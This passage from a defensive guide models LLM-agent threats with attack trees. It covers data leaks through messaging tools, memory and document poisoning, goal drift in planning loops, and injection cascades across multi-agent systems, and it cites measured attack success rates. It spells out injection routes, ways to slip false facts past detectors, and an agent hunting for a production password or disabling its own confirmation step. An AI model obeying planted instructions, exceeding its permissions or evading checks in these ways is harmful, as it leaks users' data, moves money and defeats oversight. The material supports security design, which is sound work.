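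OpenClaw's threat model recommends explicit confirmation for new recipients, which has the same weakness, since someone who has already exchanged emails with the support desk isn't new. OpenClaw also lets the owner confine messages to the current provider or the current conversation. If the developer is giving orders over Telegram, confining the agent to Telegram would stop it from emailing the records, but also from answering customers. If the conversation is the customer's own email thread, confinement wouldn't stop the agent from sending him the records. The developer could have the agent write drafts and send them herself, which is safer but leaves her with some of the work she wanted the agent to do.

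The rest of OpenClaw's threat model identifies broadly the same exits as important. It rates the remaining risk from unauthorised messages as Medium, because an attacker may get around the existing restrictions. It rates the risk from a tool that fetches web pages as High, because the tool may contact any address on the public internet. Van hamme and colleagues don't list that tool in their deployment, so a developer who had enabled it would need to add another vector to her tree.

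Output sanitisation may also have to be stricter than Van hamme and colleagues' tree suggests. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that researchers at PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated an attack in which Telegram or Discord generated a link preview, which sent the data without a click. If this second-hand account is correct, the vector they mark "click required" needs no click while previews are on, and removing only images won't be enough.

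An attacker may also be able to change the controls that the developer set. MITRE's (2026) investigation of attacks on OpenClaw describes how an adversary who had compromised the agent could change its configuration, turn off user confirmation and run commands directly on the host. MATRA scores this as IS7, separately from the leak. An attacker can combine the two by having the agent loosen the allow-list before it sends the records. The tree for IS6 should therefore include a branch for altered settings, unless the settings are stored where the agent can't write.

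### An outage and a mistake

The case study describes two other harms to the same database. In IS5, a competitor plants an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. The result is so large that the database runs out of capacity and the booking platform goes down for everyone. Manipulation and resource consumption are both rated High, so the risk score is 9.

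Van hamme and colleagues propose a time limit on queries, a cost check before each query runs, and a limit on connections. They lower the residual likelihood of all three heavy-query vectors to Low and report a risk of 3. This score has the same problem with the combination table as before, because the competitor has moderate capability and the result is Low only if the vectors require high skill. A beginner can write a query that joins a table to itself, and with a High capability fit the score would be 6.

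The suggested PostgreSQL setting, `max_connections`, applies to the whole server, so an agent that uses up all the connections stops the booking platform from connecting. A connection limit on the agent's own database account would be better. A session can normally change its own time limit, so a check outside the agent's control is more dependable than the setting alone.

IS8 has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid query but leaves out the unpaid condition, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software attempts refunds, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

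The tree has the same structure, with unexpected model behaviour in place of manipulation. Both the mistake and the harmful action have to occur, since a faulty query that only reads data would corrupt nothing. Van hamme and colleagues give the mistake a Moderate inherent likelihood, which replaces capability fit, and assume that no control reduces it. The action's likelihood is High because the agent can write to the database freely. The combination table would turn Moderate and High into High, but for accidents they cap the result at the inherent likelihood, so the overall likelihood is Moderate. With a High impact, the risk is 6.

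A read-only database account lowers the action to Low and the risk from 6 to 3. Those scores assume a High impact, but the owners rated accidental damage to the database's records Moderate and reserved High for deliberate damage. With a Moderate impact, the risk would fall from 4 to 2. The read-only account helps either way, but a team choosing what to fix first would treat a 4 as less urgent than a 6.

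The account also has to be the only one the agent can use. In this deployment, the production password is in a settings file in the agent's workspace. An agent that meets a permission error and looks for another way to finish the job might find it. The control therefore includes moving the password out of the workspace or replacing it with the password for a read-only account.

A read-only agent can't cancel even the bookings the developer wanted cancelled. To keep this function, Van hamme and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare the change as a database transaction, which a person confirms before it becomes permanent. This would work best if the confirmation showed how many bookings would change and how many of them were paid, because the developer might easily overlook a missing condition in the query.

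Running the agent in a Docker container doesn't mitigate the outage or the mistaken update, because the agent needs the database to do its work. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that a control must be applied at the layer where the harm occurs. That layer is the database for the outage and the update, and the messaging tool and the displayed reply for the leak.

### How far to trust the grades

The grades are expert judgements, but success rates have been measured for some of the steps. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tested 88 attack cases on OpenClaw with four models. When hostile content was already in the conversation, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with Sonnet 4.5, 77% with Gemini 3.1, 83% with GPT-5.4 and 40% with Opus 4.6. High is therefore a reasonable grade for manipulation with the first three models. MATRA's tables attach no percentages to the grades, so two experts could disagree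 about whether the 40% for Opus 4.6 is High or Moderate. In the default deployment, the leak scores 9 or 6 depending on that grade.

A scenario takes the score of its lowest objective, so once the exits are Low, the rate at which the model follows hostile instructions does not affect the score. An agent that follows 83% of them gets the same 3 as one that follows 40%. Anyone choosing a model will need the measured rates as well as the score.

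Van hamme and colleagues concede that taking the highest grade within an objective may understate the risk when several vectors are Moderate. If Moderate meant a 30% chance of success, at least one of three independent vectors would succeed 66% of the time, but the rule would still return Moderate. Taking the lowest grade across objectives can overstate the risk. An attacker with a 30% chance at each of two independent objectives would achieve both only 9% of the time, but the rule would again return Moderate. The errors may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed. A team with several Moderate vectors under one objective should at least record how many there are.

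The assessment leaves out threats specific to privacy, which matters because the database holds customers' personal details. It also covers only one agent. Van hamme and colleagues say that a system whose agents exchange messages would test how well the method scales, and that the trees might need extensions to follow an attack from one agent to the next.

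## Tracing an attack through memory and retrieved documents

The booking platform's customer records leak while the agent is handling one email. If the agent also saves something from that email, the attacker's text can influence sessions that start weeks later, perhaps with a different user. OWASP calls this memory poisoning (T1 and ASI06).

### What agents store

An agent's text sits in several places and lasts longer in some than in others.

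| Store | How text gets in | How long it stays | How it returns to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session context | The user, the tools and the model add to it | Until the session ends | The model rereads it at every step |
| Summaries | The model condenses a long conversation | For the session, or longer if the software saves them | The summary replaces the conversation in the context |
| Long-term notes | The model saves a fact, a preference or a record of past work | Until someone deletes or replaces them | A search finds them, or the software loads them when a session starts |
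| Document index | A person or program adds a document | Until someone removes it | A search finds passages similar to the request |

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), likewise lists the session, the index and the memory as separate places where an attack can persist. An instruction in the session context disappears when the session ends, unless something copies it into persistent storage.

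*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways this copying happens. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something. It may follow a system prompt instruction to save whatever it judges relevant. The software may have the model summarise the conversation when the context fills up or the session ends. Finally, the agent may write up a finished task as a procedure for next time.

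An attacker who controls a web page or an email can target any of these. Repeating a claim helps get it into a summary, because the model tends to treat repeated claims as important. A procedure that contains an attacker's step can get worse without further action by the attacker. Some agents revise a procedure after every run that finishes without an error, so later versions build on that step as if someone had tested it.

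When the agent looks something up, the search usually ranks notes by how similar they are to the request. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this ranking doesn't account for whether a note can be trusted, so a convincing false note can rank as high as a true one.

### Two phases, sometimes with two users

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes the cycle with two equations:

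Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The first equation gives the memory after session t, which the update U produces from the previous memory and the session record τ. The second gives the text c that the retriever ρ finds for the user's request x at the start of session t. The only memory in the second equation is Mₜ₋₁, so if the agent encounters text in session 5, it can't retrieve that text from memory until session 6. Some agents save notes mid-session, which shortens the gap, but the write still has to come before the read. The tree therefore needs a write phase and a read phase joined by a sequential AND.

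The split also makes the team write down, for each phase, who is using the agent, what it can do and whose text it reads. The agent might save the false note while summarising a newsletter, with no power to spend money, and retrieve it a month later while paying an invoice. Someone reviewing only the newsletter session would find a low-risk task with few permissions, and someone reviewing only the payment session would find a trusted user making an ordinary request.

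An attacker may need little access in the write phase. *PerMIT* (2026) describes the Trojan Hippo attack, which uses a single untrusted tool call to plant a dormant entry that activates only in a later session. It also cites work in which shared memory contaminated other users' sessions without an attacker, so the same tree can include accidental contamination.

### The free charter flight

In OWASP's example, an attacker repeatedly reinforces a false pricing rule in a travel agent's memory until the agent treats charter flights as free. The attacker can then book flights without passing the payment check. OWASP doesn't specify whether customers share a memory or why the payment check fails. The tree below assumes a shared memory and an attacker who is an ordinary customer.

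- **Root (SAND): the company issues a charter ticket without payment**
  - Write phase (SAND)
    - The attacker tells the agent, in one or more conversations, that charter flights are free
    - The agent saves this as a pricing rule
  - The rule is still in memory when somebody asks for a charter flight
  - Read phase (SAND)
    - The agent retrieves the rule
    - The agent applies it and sets the price to zero
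    - The booking system accepts that price and issues the ticket

Controls can act at four points on this path.

| Point | Possible control | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Refuse to save prices or payment rules from customers' conversations | The agent may save the claim in another form, such as a record that an earlier customer flew free |
| Storage | Label each note with its source, set an expiry date and keep snapshots | Someone has to notice the bad note before restoring a snapshot |
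| Retrieval | Leave out notes that came from customers when the task involves a price | The source label must survive summarising and merging |
| Before the action | Have the booking system look up the fare and require payment | It protects only decisions for which an authoritative record exists |

The fare lookup is the best of these four controls against this attack because it works whatever the agent has in memory. The agent does not need to remember prices that a database already holds. The other three controls matter more where no such database exists, for example if the false note says that a hotel is safe and quiet.

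Giving each customer a separate memory leaves the attack in the tree, because the attacker can still poison his own memory and come back to book. He controls the request in both phases, so he can ask for a charter flight and make retrieval almost certain. Separate memories do limit the company's loss to his own bookings, whereas with a shared memory every customer who wants a charter flight might get one free.

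### Sixty sessions instead of one

Persistence gives a weak attack many chances. Suppose the agent retrieves a poisoned entry in 5% of sessions. The chance that it does so at least once in 60 sessions is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Retrieval alone does no harm, so the calculation also needs the write phase and the action. With invented figures, let the attacker have a 20% chance of getting the rule saved, and let a retrieved rule lead to a free ticket 30% of the time. In any one session, the chance of a free ticket is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003. Over 60 sessions it is

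0.2 × (1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.3)⁶⁰) ≈ 0.12,

about forty times as high.

Multiplying 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.3 gives 0.057, which is too low because it includes only one chance for the agent to act on the rule, however often the agent retrieves it. Drawing a branch for each session, with its own copy of the write phase, gives 0.165, which is too high, as is usual when a leaf is repeated.

The formula treats the sessions as independent, but what the agent retrieves depends on what people ask. Suppose each customer has a separate memory containing the false rule, and one customer in twenty always asks about charter flights while the rest never do. The average retrieval rate is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen customer's rule is retrieved at least once in 60 sessions is also 5%, not the 95% the formula gives. The model's reactions aren't independent either, because a model that ignores the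 rule once may well ignore it every time.

The rate can also change over time, because new notes may push the false one down the ranking, while a record of the first free booking may support it. The agent's design matters even more. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the entry is always in the context. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

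An expiry date reduces the exponent. If the software deletes the rule after ten sessions, the chance of at least one retrieval falls from 95% to 40%, and the chance of a free ticket from about 12% to 3%. Each retrieval also gives the company another chance to notice the problem. An accountant would presumably notice free charter flights, but the company might miss a note that adds a stranger to confidential emails.

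### Poisoned documents

An attack through a poisoned document has the same two phases, but the agent often takes no part in the first. In Schneider's scenario, an attacker uploads a technical document with hidden instructions to a company's knowledge base. An employee later asks a question, the retriever finds the relevant passage, and the assistant recommends a phishing site. A team can check the ordinary upload permissions that determine whether an attacker can write to the index, but it is much harder to predict whether he can write to the agent's own notes, because that depends partly on the model's judgement.

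Dehghantanha separates attacks on indexing from attacks on retrieval. To poison the index, an attacker must be able to change the collection, and the poisoned entry stays there until someone removes it. Manipulating a search to return an unsuitable document leaves no lasting entry. EchoLeak used the victim's mailbox as the document store, so the attacker only had to email her to add a document.

Schneider puts controls at several points: scanning documents before indexing them, labelling each passage with its source, separating retrieved text from instructions in the prompt, and checking answers for unexpected links. He also considers a document that is accurate except for one slightly altered recommendation. A scanner looking for instructions would find none in it, and a trusted employee may have uploaded it. For sensitive subjects such as finance, he would therefore retrieve only from verified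 sources, which excludes most employees' uploads.

If the agent has summarised the bad document in its notes, deleting the document doesn't remove the summary, so the team needs to delete both. The team should draw an arrow from the document index to the memory store wherever the agent can save what it has retrieved.

### How well the attacks work in experiments

Early experiments gave the attacker a lot of access. AgentPoison, in 2024, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base. PoisonedRAG, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, attacked document collections and achieved high success rates in experiments, according to Schneider. Later work has concentrated on how an attacker without direct access could insert a malicious entry.

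Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe MINJA, an attack that requires only an ordinary user's account on an agent with a shared memory. In one version, the attacker asks a medical agent about patient A while claiming that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent answers with B's data and saves the exchange as an example of past work. The attacker repeats this with a shorter claim each time, until the memory holds normal-looking questions about A answered with B's data. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves these examples and imitates them.

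The researchers tested MINJA on a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim led to the wrong target. But the memories were small, starting with four records or none. When the researchers raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one medical dataset fell from 69% to 31%. On the other medical dataset and the shopping task, it stayed above 80%. A large memory may therefore protect some agents, but teams can't rely on it without testing.

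In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe GhostWriter, an attack launched from entirely outside the system by email or calendar invitation. In their main example, a message claims that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it writes to the attacker instead. Torres et al. ran 16 scenarios against five memory designs and four models. Each scenario started with the memory of a simulated working week.

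Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and HERMES with 3,240 cases, all using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they checked whether the attacker's instruction was in memory and then started a new session with a related request.

| Experiment | Route into memory | Entry stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | The attacker's own queries, shared memory | 98.2% | 76.8% of the victim's queries |
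| Torres and colleagues | Emails and calendar invitations | About 98% | About 60% activation |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | Web pages, emails, files and other outside content | 34% | 17% of stored entries |
| Dash and colleagues, HERMES | The same | 67% | 65% of stored entries |

The rates in the last column have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. For Dash and colleagues' results, multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. These figures cover a single follow-up session, and a stored entry may be present for many more.

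A team that measures only how often an attack writes to memory can misjudge which attack to fix. On OpenClaw, direct commands to remember something got into memory in 18% of cases, compared with 68% for text designed to take effect when the user said something like "yes". But the agent later acted on 44% of the entries from direct commands and only 14% of the others. Overall, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, in 8% and 9% of cases.

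These figures come from simulated offices and public datasets. For email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues also put the hostile text in a labelled block beside the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it. The rates could be higher or lower when an agent fetches the text itself.

### Screening what goes in and what comes out

Detectors for prompt injection look for text that gives orders, so they can miss false statements, such as a wrong address or price. When Torres and colleagues used a GPT model to detect injections, it caught 85% of their messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely stated false facts. DataFilter, a model trained for this task, caught none of either. Dash and colleagues found a milder form of the same weakness. Their best detector caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or triggers and 43% of those without. Retraining another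 detector on memory attacks raised its overall detection rate only from 38% to 48%.

Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, decides what the agent may save and can also screen what it retrieves. The arithmetic of its middle setting shows how difficult false facts are. A language model scores each candidate note's type t, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and its origin o, from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. The policy rejects the note if

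t × (1 − o) ≥ 0.6.

A fact has t = 0, so it passes this test whatever its source. Contact information has t = 0.1, so the forged address change passes too. The note must also score above 0.4 for usefulness, which is 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust. A note that the judge rates as essential scores 0.6 even with zero trust. The formula may partly explain why this setting still admitted at least 70% of the planted notes with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

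In the strictest setting, one model is asked directly whether a note could change the agent's behaviour, and a second model checks its answers. This setting admitted an average of 15% of the planted notes with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. With the retrieval screen added, overall attack success averaged below 12% with those three models and 20% with Llama, with little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. However, the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and an attacker who had read the checklist could write a message to satisfy it.

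An attacker can also make each note look harmless. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared single false records with two less obvious kinds of attack, in 1,227 cases on ten models. One kind splits a false claim between notes. In the travel example, one note might say that charter flights belong to the loyalty scheme, and another that flights in the scheme cost nothing. The other stays dormant until a particular situation arises, such as the month-end report. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

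| Defence | Single false record | Split across records | Dormant until triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check at writing | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks made when records are written have a structural blind spot. The figures only partly support this, since the consistency check also prevented more than half of the successful attacks that used split records and nearly two thirds of those that used dormant ones. The retrieval defence helped most against split records, probably because the agent usually has to retrieve all the fragments together. In the attack tree, the fragments form an AND node in the read phase, so pushing one of them down the ranking can break the attack. A dormant record works alone, so it can't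 be disrupted this way. The combined defence reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than one percentage point.

Some attackers may only want to make an agent's memory useless. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that accuracy on LongMemEval, a test of long-term recall, fell from 85% to 30% when false statements made up 1.2% of the memory. The system's write screen caught 83% of indirect prompt injections, but the false statements contained no instructions for it to catch. Ranking memories by their source did no measurably better than no defence. A team that counted only successful hijackings would miss this damage, because an agent with a useless memory may never do what an attacker asks.

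### Incidents in deployed products

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Dash and colleagues write that real-world incidents have shown memory poisoning in Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. They cite a 2025 report by the security researcher Rehberger for Gemini, Microsoft's own security researchers for Azure, and the security company Palo Alto Networks for Bedrock, but give no victims or losses for any of the incidents. Security researchers often publish attacks that they have carried out on their own accounts, so these reports are good evidence that the products were vulnerable but weak evidence that criminals have used the method.

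Torres and colleagues cite a real attack in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's support chatbot. They use it to show how false information can manipulate an agent, but the attack doesn't appear to have involved a poisoned memory.

There may also be few known cases because they are hard to recognise. An investigator who opens the log of the harmful session finds an ordinary request from a legitimate user, and the hostile email may be months old. To connect the session to the email, the log has to record which notes the agent retrieved, and each note has to record the session and source it came from.

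## Tracing an attack through planning loops and other agents

A hostile email or a poisoned note does harm only if it changes what the agent does next. The agent chooses its next action on every pass through its loop, so each pass gives the injected text another chance to influence that choice. If the agent delegates part of the job, it can also pass the text on to another agent.

This is the goal manipulation that OWASP lists as T6 and, in the Top 10, as ASI01.

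### Where a plan can change

Dehghantanha's example is a coding assistant with web access and a shell. A developer asks it to find trending Python projects and set one up on her machine.

Her request may already contain hostile text, for example if she pastes in a stranger's bug report. The agent then has no clean statement of the task to go back to.

In Dehghantanha's scenario, the attack comes later, while the agent is setting subtasks. The agent opens the project's README file and finds an instruction to download and run a program. Setting up a project often means running commands from its README, so the attacker's command looks like another subtask. The agent's overall goal hasn't changed, and it sets up the project as the developer asked, but it also runs the attacker's program.

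The subtasks can also be right and the tool wrong, as with the malicious package-manager server in the credential tree.

Fake error messages are a particularly good way to attack an agent, because real ones often tell the reader what to do instead. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) tests this on AutoGen and Crew AI, two open-source frameworks in which an orchestrator assigns work to other agents. The researchers put fake errors in text, image and video files, using three templates that imitated a Python error, a refused request from a WordPress site, and a generic "Access Denied" message. They counted an attack as successful only if it reached the agent that runs code, not if a model merely repeated the attacker's words. They had modified that agent to write a unique string to a file instead of running the attacker's program.

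A false failure can also stop an agent from completing its task. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes an injection that made a robot's agent treat a fridge as broken. The agent could not carry out the alternative action either, so the attack amounted to a denial of service.

The same study measured how soon behaviour changed. When the attacker addressed the agent directly, the median deviation came at step 0 or 1. When the hostile text was in something the robot observed, the median was between step 5 and step 19. These figures cover four of the five attack strategies, for which the two routes' success rates differed by at most ten percentage points. Some of the delay is presumably the time the robot takes to come across the text. A test that stops after three or four steps would still miss most attacks that arrive through observed text.

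*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) makes the position of the hostile text a variable in its own right. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and tool calls. The researchers add the injection to the result of tool call number *d* and calculate

ASR(*d*) = (scenarios in which the attacker's target string appears in an action's arguments) / (all scenarios).

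With 20 scenarios, one more success raises the rate by five percentage points, so small differences between depths mean little. The measure also counts only attacks that put a known string into a tool call, so it would miss a slow shift in an agent's priorities.

### Sudden changes and gradual drift

OWASP gives five scenarios for T6, including three kinds of plan injection. In direct plan injection, an attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and chain its tools to send out data or unauthorised emails. In indirect plan injection, the instructions arrive in a crafted tool result. Both can replace the agent's goal in a single step. In gradual plan injection, the attacker adds small subgoals one at a time, and each new plan still looks like a logical continuation of the last.

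"Direct" and "indirect" describe an attack's route and "gradual" describes its pace, so an attack can be both indirect and gradual. Suppose a company asks an agent to compare three suppliers of office chairs. One supplier's documents suggest considering delivery times, which is reasonable. They then suggest excluding suppliers with nothing in stock, and later that a fair comparison requires a sample. The agent ends up placing an order with that supplier, though nobody asked it to order anything.

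OWASP recommends having a second model check the agent and flag significant deviations from its goal. This check can miss gradual drift if the second model compares each plan only with the previous one. If the model rates the difference between two plans from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm above 0.2, four changes of 0.15 each would pass, although the last plan could be 0.6 away from the first. Comparing every plan with the user's original request would catch this, provided the agent cannot edit the stored request. It would also produce more false alarms, because even an uncompromised agent has to change its plan when, for example, a supplier has closed.

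In an attack tree, a sudden change of goal can be a single leaf, while gradual drift needs several leaves in sequence. If, to use invented figures, an agent accepts each of four small changes 80% of the time, the drift succeeds 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. That is better for the attacker than a blunt order that the model follows 20% of the time. The attacker may not need repeated access, because a document stays in the context and the model rereads it at every step.

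OWASP's other two scenarios fit the contrast between sudden and gradual less neatly. In a reflection loop trap, the attacker gets the agent to analyse itself endlessly, which uses up resources and prevents it from acting. A limit on the number of steps would end the loop, and a team could equally classify the attack as resource overload (T4). In the last scenario, the attacker corrupts the way an agent learns from experience, so its decisions get worse over time, much as they do when a procedure in its memory is poisoned.

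### Unrolling the loop

An attack tree cannot contain a cycle, so to represent an agent loop the team has to unroll it by drawing a new copy for each step.

An attack tree that includes every sequence of actions soon becomes unmanageable. A support agent might have five actions: read a customer's message, search the help pages, look up an account, ask for refund permission, and issue a refund. There are 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences over four steps and nearly ten million over ten. Most are harmless or pointless, but the team would still have to rule them out.

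Dehghantanha's causal threat graph has the same limitation. It is a directed acyclic graph, so its arrows never lead back to an earlier node. Each arrow shows the attacker's technique and the condition it depends on. This suits a single known attack, but if the attack passes through the planner twice, the planner has to appear twice in the graph.

The simplest remedy is to cap the depth, for example by modelling only the first four steps, but this misses every attack that takes longer. In the robot study, a cap of four would exclude at least half of the deviations caused by observed text, although a robot's steps may be smaller than an office agent's. The cap misses much less if the software actually stops the agent after four steps. Even then, a user can type "continue", and a saved note can carry the attack into another session.

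A team can also merge states that have the same privileges and the same exposure to untrusted text. For the support agent, suppose it matters only whether the agent has refund permission and whether it has read anything an outsider wrote. That makes four states, and with five actions available in each, the diagram needs at most 20 arrows however long the agent runs. The dangerous arrow is a refund issued when the agent has both refund permission and an outsider's text in its context.

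Merging states discards the history of how the agent reached them. An agent may get refund permission for a good reason and then read a hostile message, or it may read the message first and request the permission because of it. Both sequences end in the same state, but a check on permission requests would help only in the second case. Merging also hides gradual drift, because the agent can go through ten increasingly strange plans without a change in its privileges or exposure.

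The third remedy is an attack graph, in which the nodes are states of the system and the arrows are steps that may lead back to an earlier state. This represents a loop directly, but only when combined with merging. The context grows at every step, so if the team treated each new context as a separate state, the agent would never return to an earlier one and the graph would unroll again.

An attack graph also gives up the simple arithmetic of AND and OR nodes. The team has to calculate the chance of eventually reaching the harmful state. Suppose that on each pass the agent follows an injected instruction 10% of the time, finishes the task safely 30% of the time, and otherwise goes round again. The chance that it eventually follows the instruction is

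0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25.

Stopping after four passes gives 0.22, which is close. But the calculation assumes the same 10% on every pass, and a model that has ignored an instruction three times may well keep ignoring it. Conditions that must all hold are also harder to show, because the team has to build each combination into the states.

It probably makes sense for most teams to use a small graph with merged states to find which dangerous states the agent can reach, and then draw an attack tree for each of the few paths that matter.

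### The customer-service cascade

In a system with several agents, the planning loop also passes through other models. Schneider works through a customer-service system with four agents. The triage agent reads and routes customers' messages, and has the most contact with strangers. The knowledge agent looks things up. The transaction agent changes accounts and moves money, which gives it the most power of the four. The supervisor agent coordinates and audits the other three.

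Schneider does not say exactly what the unauthorised change is. In the table below, the customer writes about a late parcel and hides an instruction to change the payout details on someone else's account.

| Agent | What it receives | Why it accepts this | What it passes on | What its log shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | The ticket with the hidden instruction | Reading tickets is its job | A request to the knowledge agent, with the instruction in the context | Ticket received and routed |
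| Knowledge | The request from triage | It comes from a peer through the usual channel | Correct delivery information, with the instruction still attached | Documents retrieved and returned |
| Transaction | The information and the instruction | It treats upstream agents as having validated the request | New payout details on the account | Request from an authorised peer, account updated |
| Supervisor | The record of the exchange | Every message followed the protocol | An entry marking the change as legitimate | A complete and valid transaction |

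The ticket's text field is one possible entry point. In his slides, Schneider adds the metadata of an attached file and the customer's saved preferences.

In the slides, triage also passes the hostile context directly to the transaction agent, whereas in his article the knowledge agent passes it on. One of the controls he recommends is to prevent triage from instructing the transaction agent directly. That would stop the attack in the slides but not the one in the article, which goes through the knowledge agent. The restriction therefore has to apply to the customer's text, whichever agent delivers it.

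Schneider's attack tree joins the steps with an AND node and includes the supervisor's failure to object as one of them. Whether that step belongs there depends on when the supervisor acts. If the supervisor has to approve the change beforehand, the attack needs its approval. If it only writes the audit log, the money may be gone before it reads anything, so the theft doesn't depend on the supervisor missing the change. A team that still included the step, with a 50% chance of the audit missing the change, would wrongly halve the calculated likelihood of theft. The step would belong in a tree for undetected theft.

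### Why each log looks normal

Each agent in the cascade does what its designers built it to do, so monitoring one agent at a time finds nothing unusual. Schneider proposes correlating the logs of all the agents and checking whether the whole sequence fits what the user originally wanted. The sequence here doesn't fit, because a question about a late parcel gives no reason to change payout details.

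To make that comparison, the company needs the same ticket number in all four logs, a record of what each agent delegated and to which agent, and the original request. It also needs to log every channel the agents use, including unapproved ones. If a language model does the comparing, it would be safer for it to compare the action with the category the customer chose on the contact form than with the whole ticket, since the hidden instruction could influence that model too.

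An attacker can get past this check by openly asking to change the payout details, because the action then matches the request. An ordinary permission check in the account system stops him by checking whether the customer making the request owns the account. The transaction agent's own authority to edit accounts is not enough, because it can edit everybody's. The company still needs the first check to catch actions the customer did not ask for.

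### Poisoned messages, rogue agents and abused delegation

Schneider classifies the cascade mainly as agent communication poisoning (T12), with goal manipulation at each hop. T12 also covers less obvious attacks, such as delaying messages or creating artificial disagreements until the agents can no longer solve problems together.

Schneider's labels do not include human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14), but T14 arguably describes the whole attack better, since an outside customer exploits the trust between the agents. In one of OWASP's examples of T14, the attacker gets agents that depend on each other to pass a request back and forth until one grants access on the assumption that another has already checked it. A tree that follows the request only once from agent to agent would not include this attack. An attack graph shows it as a cycle, and the team can ask whether any agent on the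 cycle does its own check.

In one of OWASP's examples of T13, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent payment through several agents with low privileges, so that each gives part of the approval and nobody reviews the whole payment. In another, a compromised agent includes malicious logic in its reasoning, and the agents that use its output adopt that logic and pass it on.

The hijacked triage agent could also be called rogue, at least while it is handling the hostile ticket. But that label could mislead the company into thinking that shutting down the agent would fix the problem. It would not, because a new copy would react to the same ticket in the same way.

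### OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published in April of that year, applies the threat list from *Agentic AI* to real-world systems with several agents. It uses the seven layers of MAESTRO. It also names four agentic factors, which Schneider uses as a final check for gaps:

- Non-determinism: the same input can produce different outputs. The hostile ticket might fail on Monday and work on Tuesday.
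- Autonomy: the agents choose actions that nobody specified in advance.
- Agent identity management: it may be unclear whether the customer, triage or the transaction agent is responsible for a change.
- Agent-to-agent communication: agents often trust one another's messages without verifying them.

Because agents are non-deterministic, one successful unit test proves little, but running the same test a hundred times gives a usable estimate of how often the agent fails. The conclusion in Schneider's slides that unit tests prove nothing therefore goes too far.

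*Case Studies*, a document derived from the guide, summarises the three systems the guide analyses and stresses that the scenarios are plausible, not real incidents. One is built on ElizaOS, a system of agents that carry out blockchain transactions and accept third-party plugins. The analysis finds that a malicious plugin could steal an agent's credentials and wallet keys, which is enough to drain its funds. A faulty or manipulated agent could get stuck in a loop and submit transactions repeatedly, paying a fee each time. Several agents could also react to the same market signal, push the price down, then react to the fall and cause a crash that none of them intended.

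Blockchain transactions are practically impossible to reverse, so the recommended controls are preventive. They are hard spending limits and circuit breakers that halt an agent automatically. A spending limit on each agent would contain the runaway loop. It would do much less to prevent the crash, because fifty agents could sell at the same time while each stayed within its own limit, so that risk needs a limit on their combined activity.

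Another of the three systems uses a single agent to process expense claims. Its most dangerous path begins when the model invents an expense rule. The search then returns policy passages that seem to support the rule, and the agent approves the claim. This can happen without an attacker, and a review of the search component alone would find only genuine policy text.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists several failures that the OWASP guide does not model well, including breakdowns in reasoning along a chain where one agent plans and another executes, delegation that gradually expands an agent's powers, agents that overfit to a metric, and covert coordination. OWASP's threat list mentions delegation loops under T14 but does not explain how powers build up from one delegation to the next.

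### How often injections spread

Experimental results differ on how easily an injection spreads from one agent to another. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) cites work by Lee and Tiwari in which one compromised agent passed an injection to others through ordinary messages, and it spread through the network much like a disease. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that attempts to extract a secret from a group chat of agents mostly failed. In one case an agent revealed the secret, but the other two agents did not repeat it. Other attacks on the group succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time, depending on the prompt and the task.

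*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports rates for a system of six agents:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hijacking the orchestrator's task directly | 16% |
| Injection through messages between agents | 31% |
| Cascade through a manipulated orchestrator | 28% |

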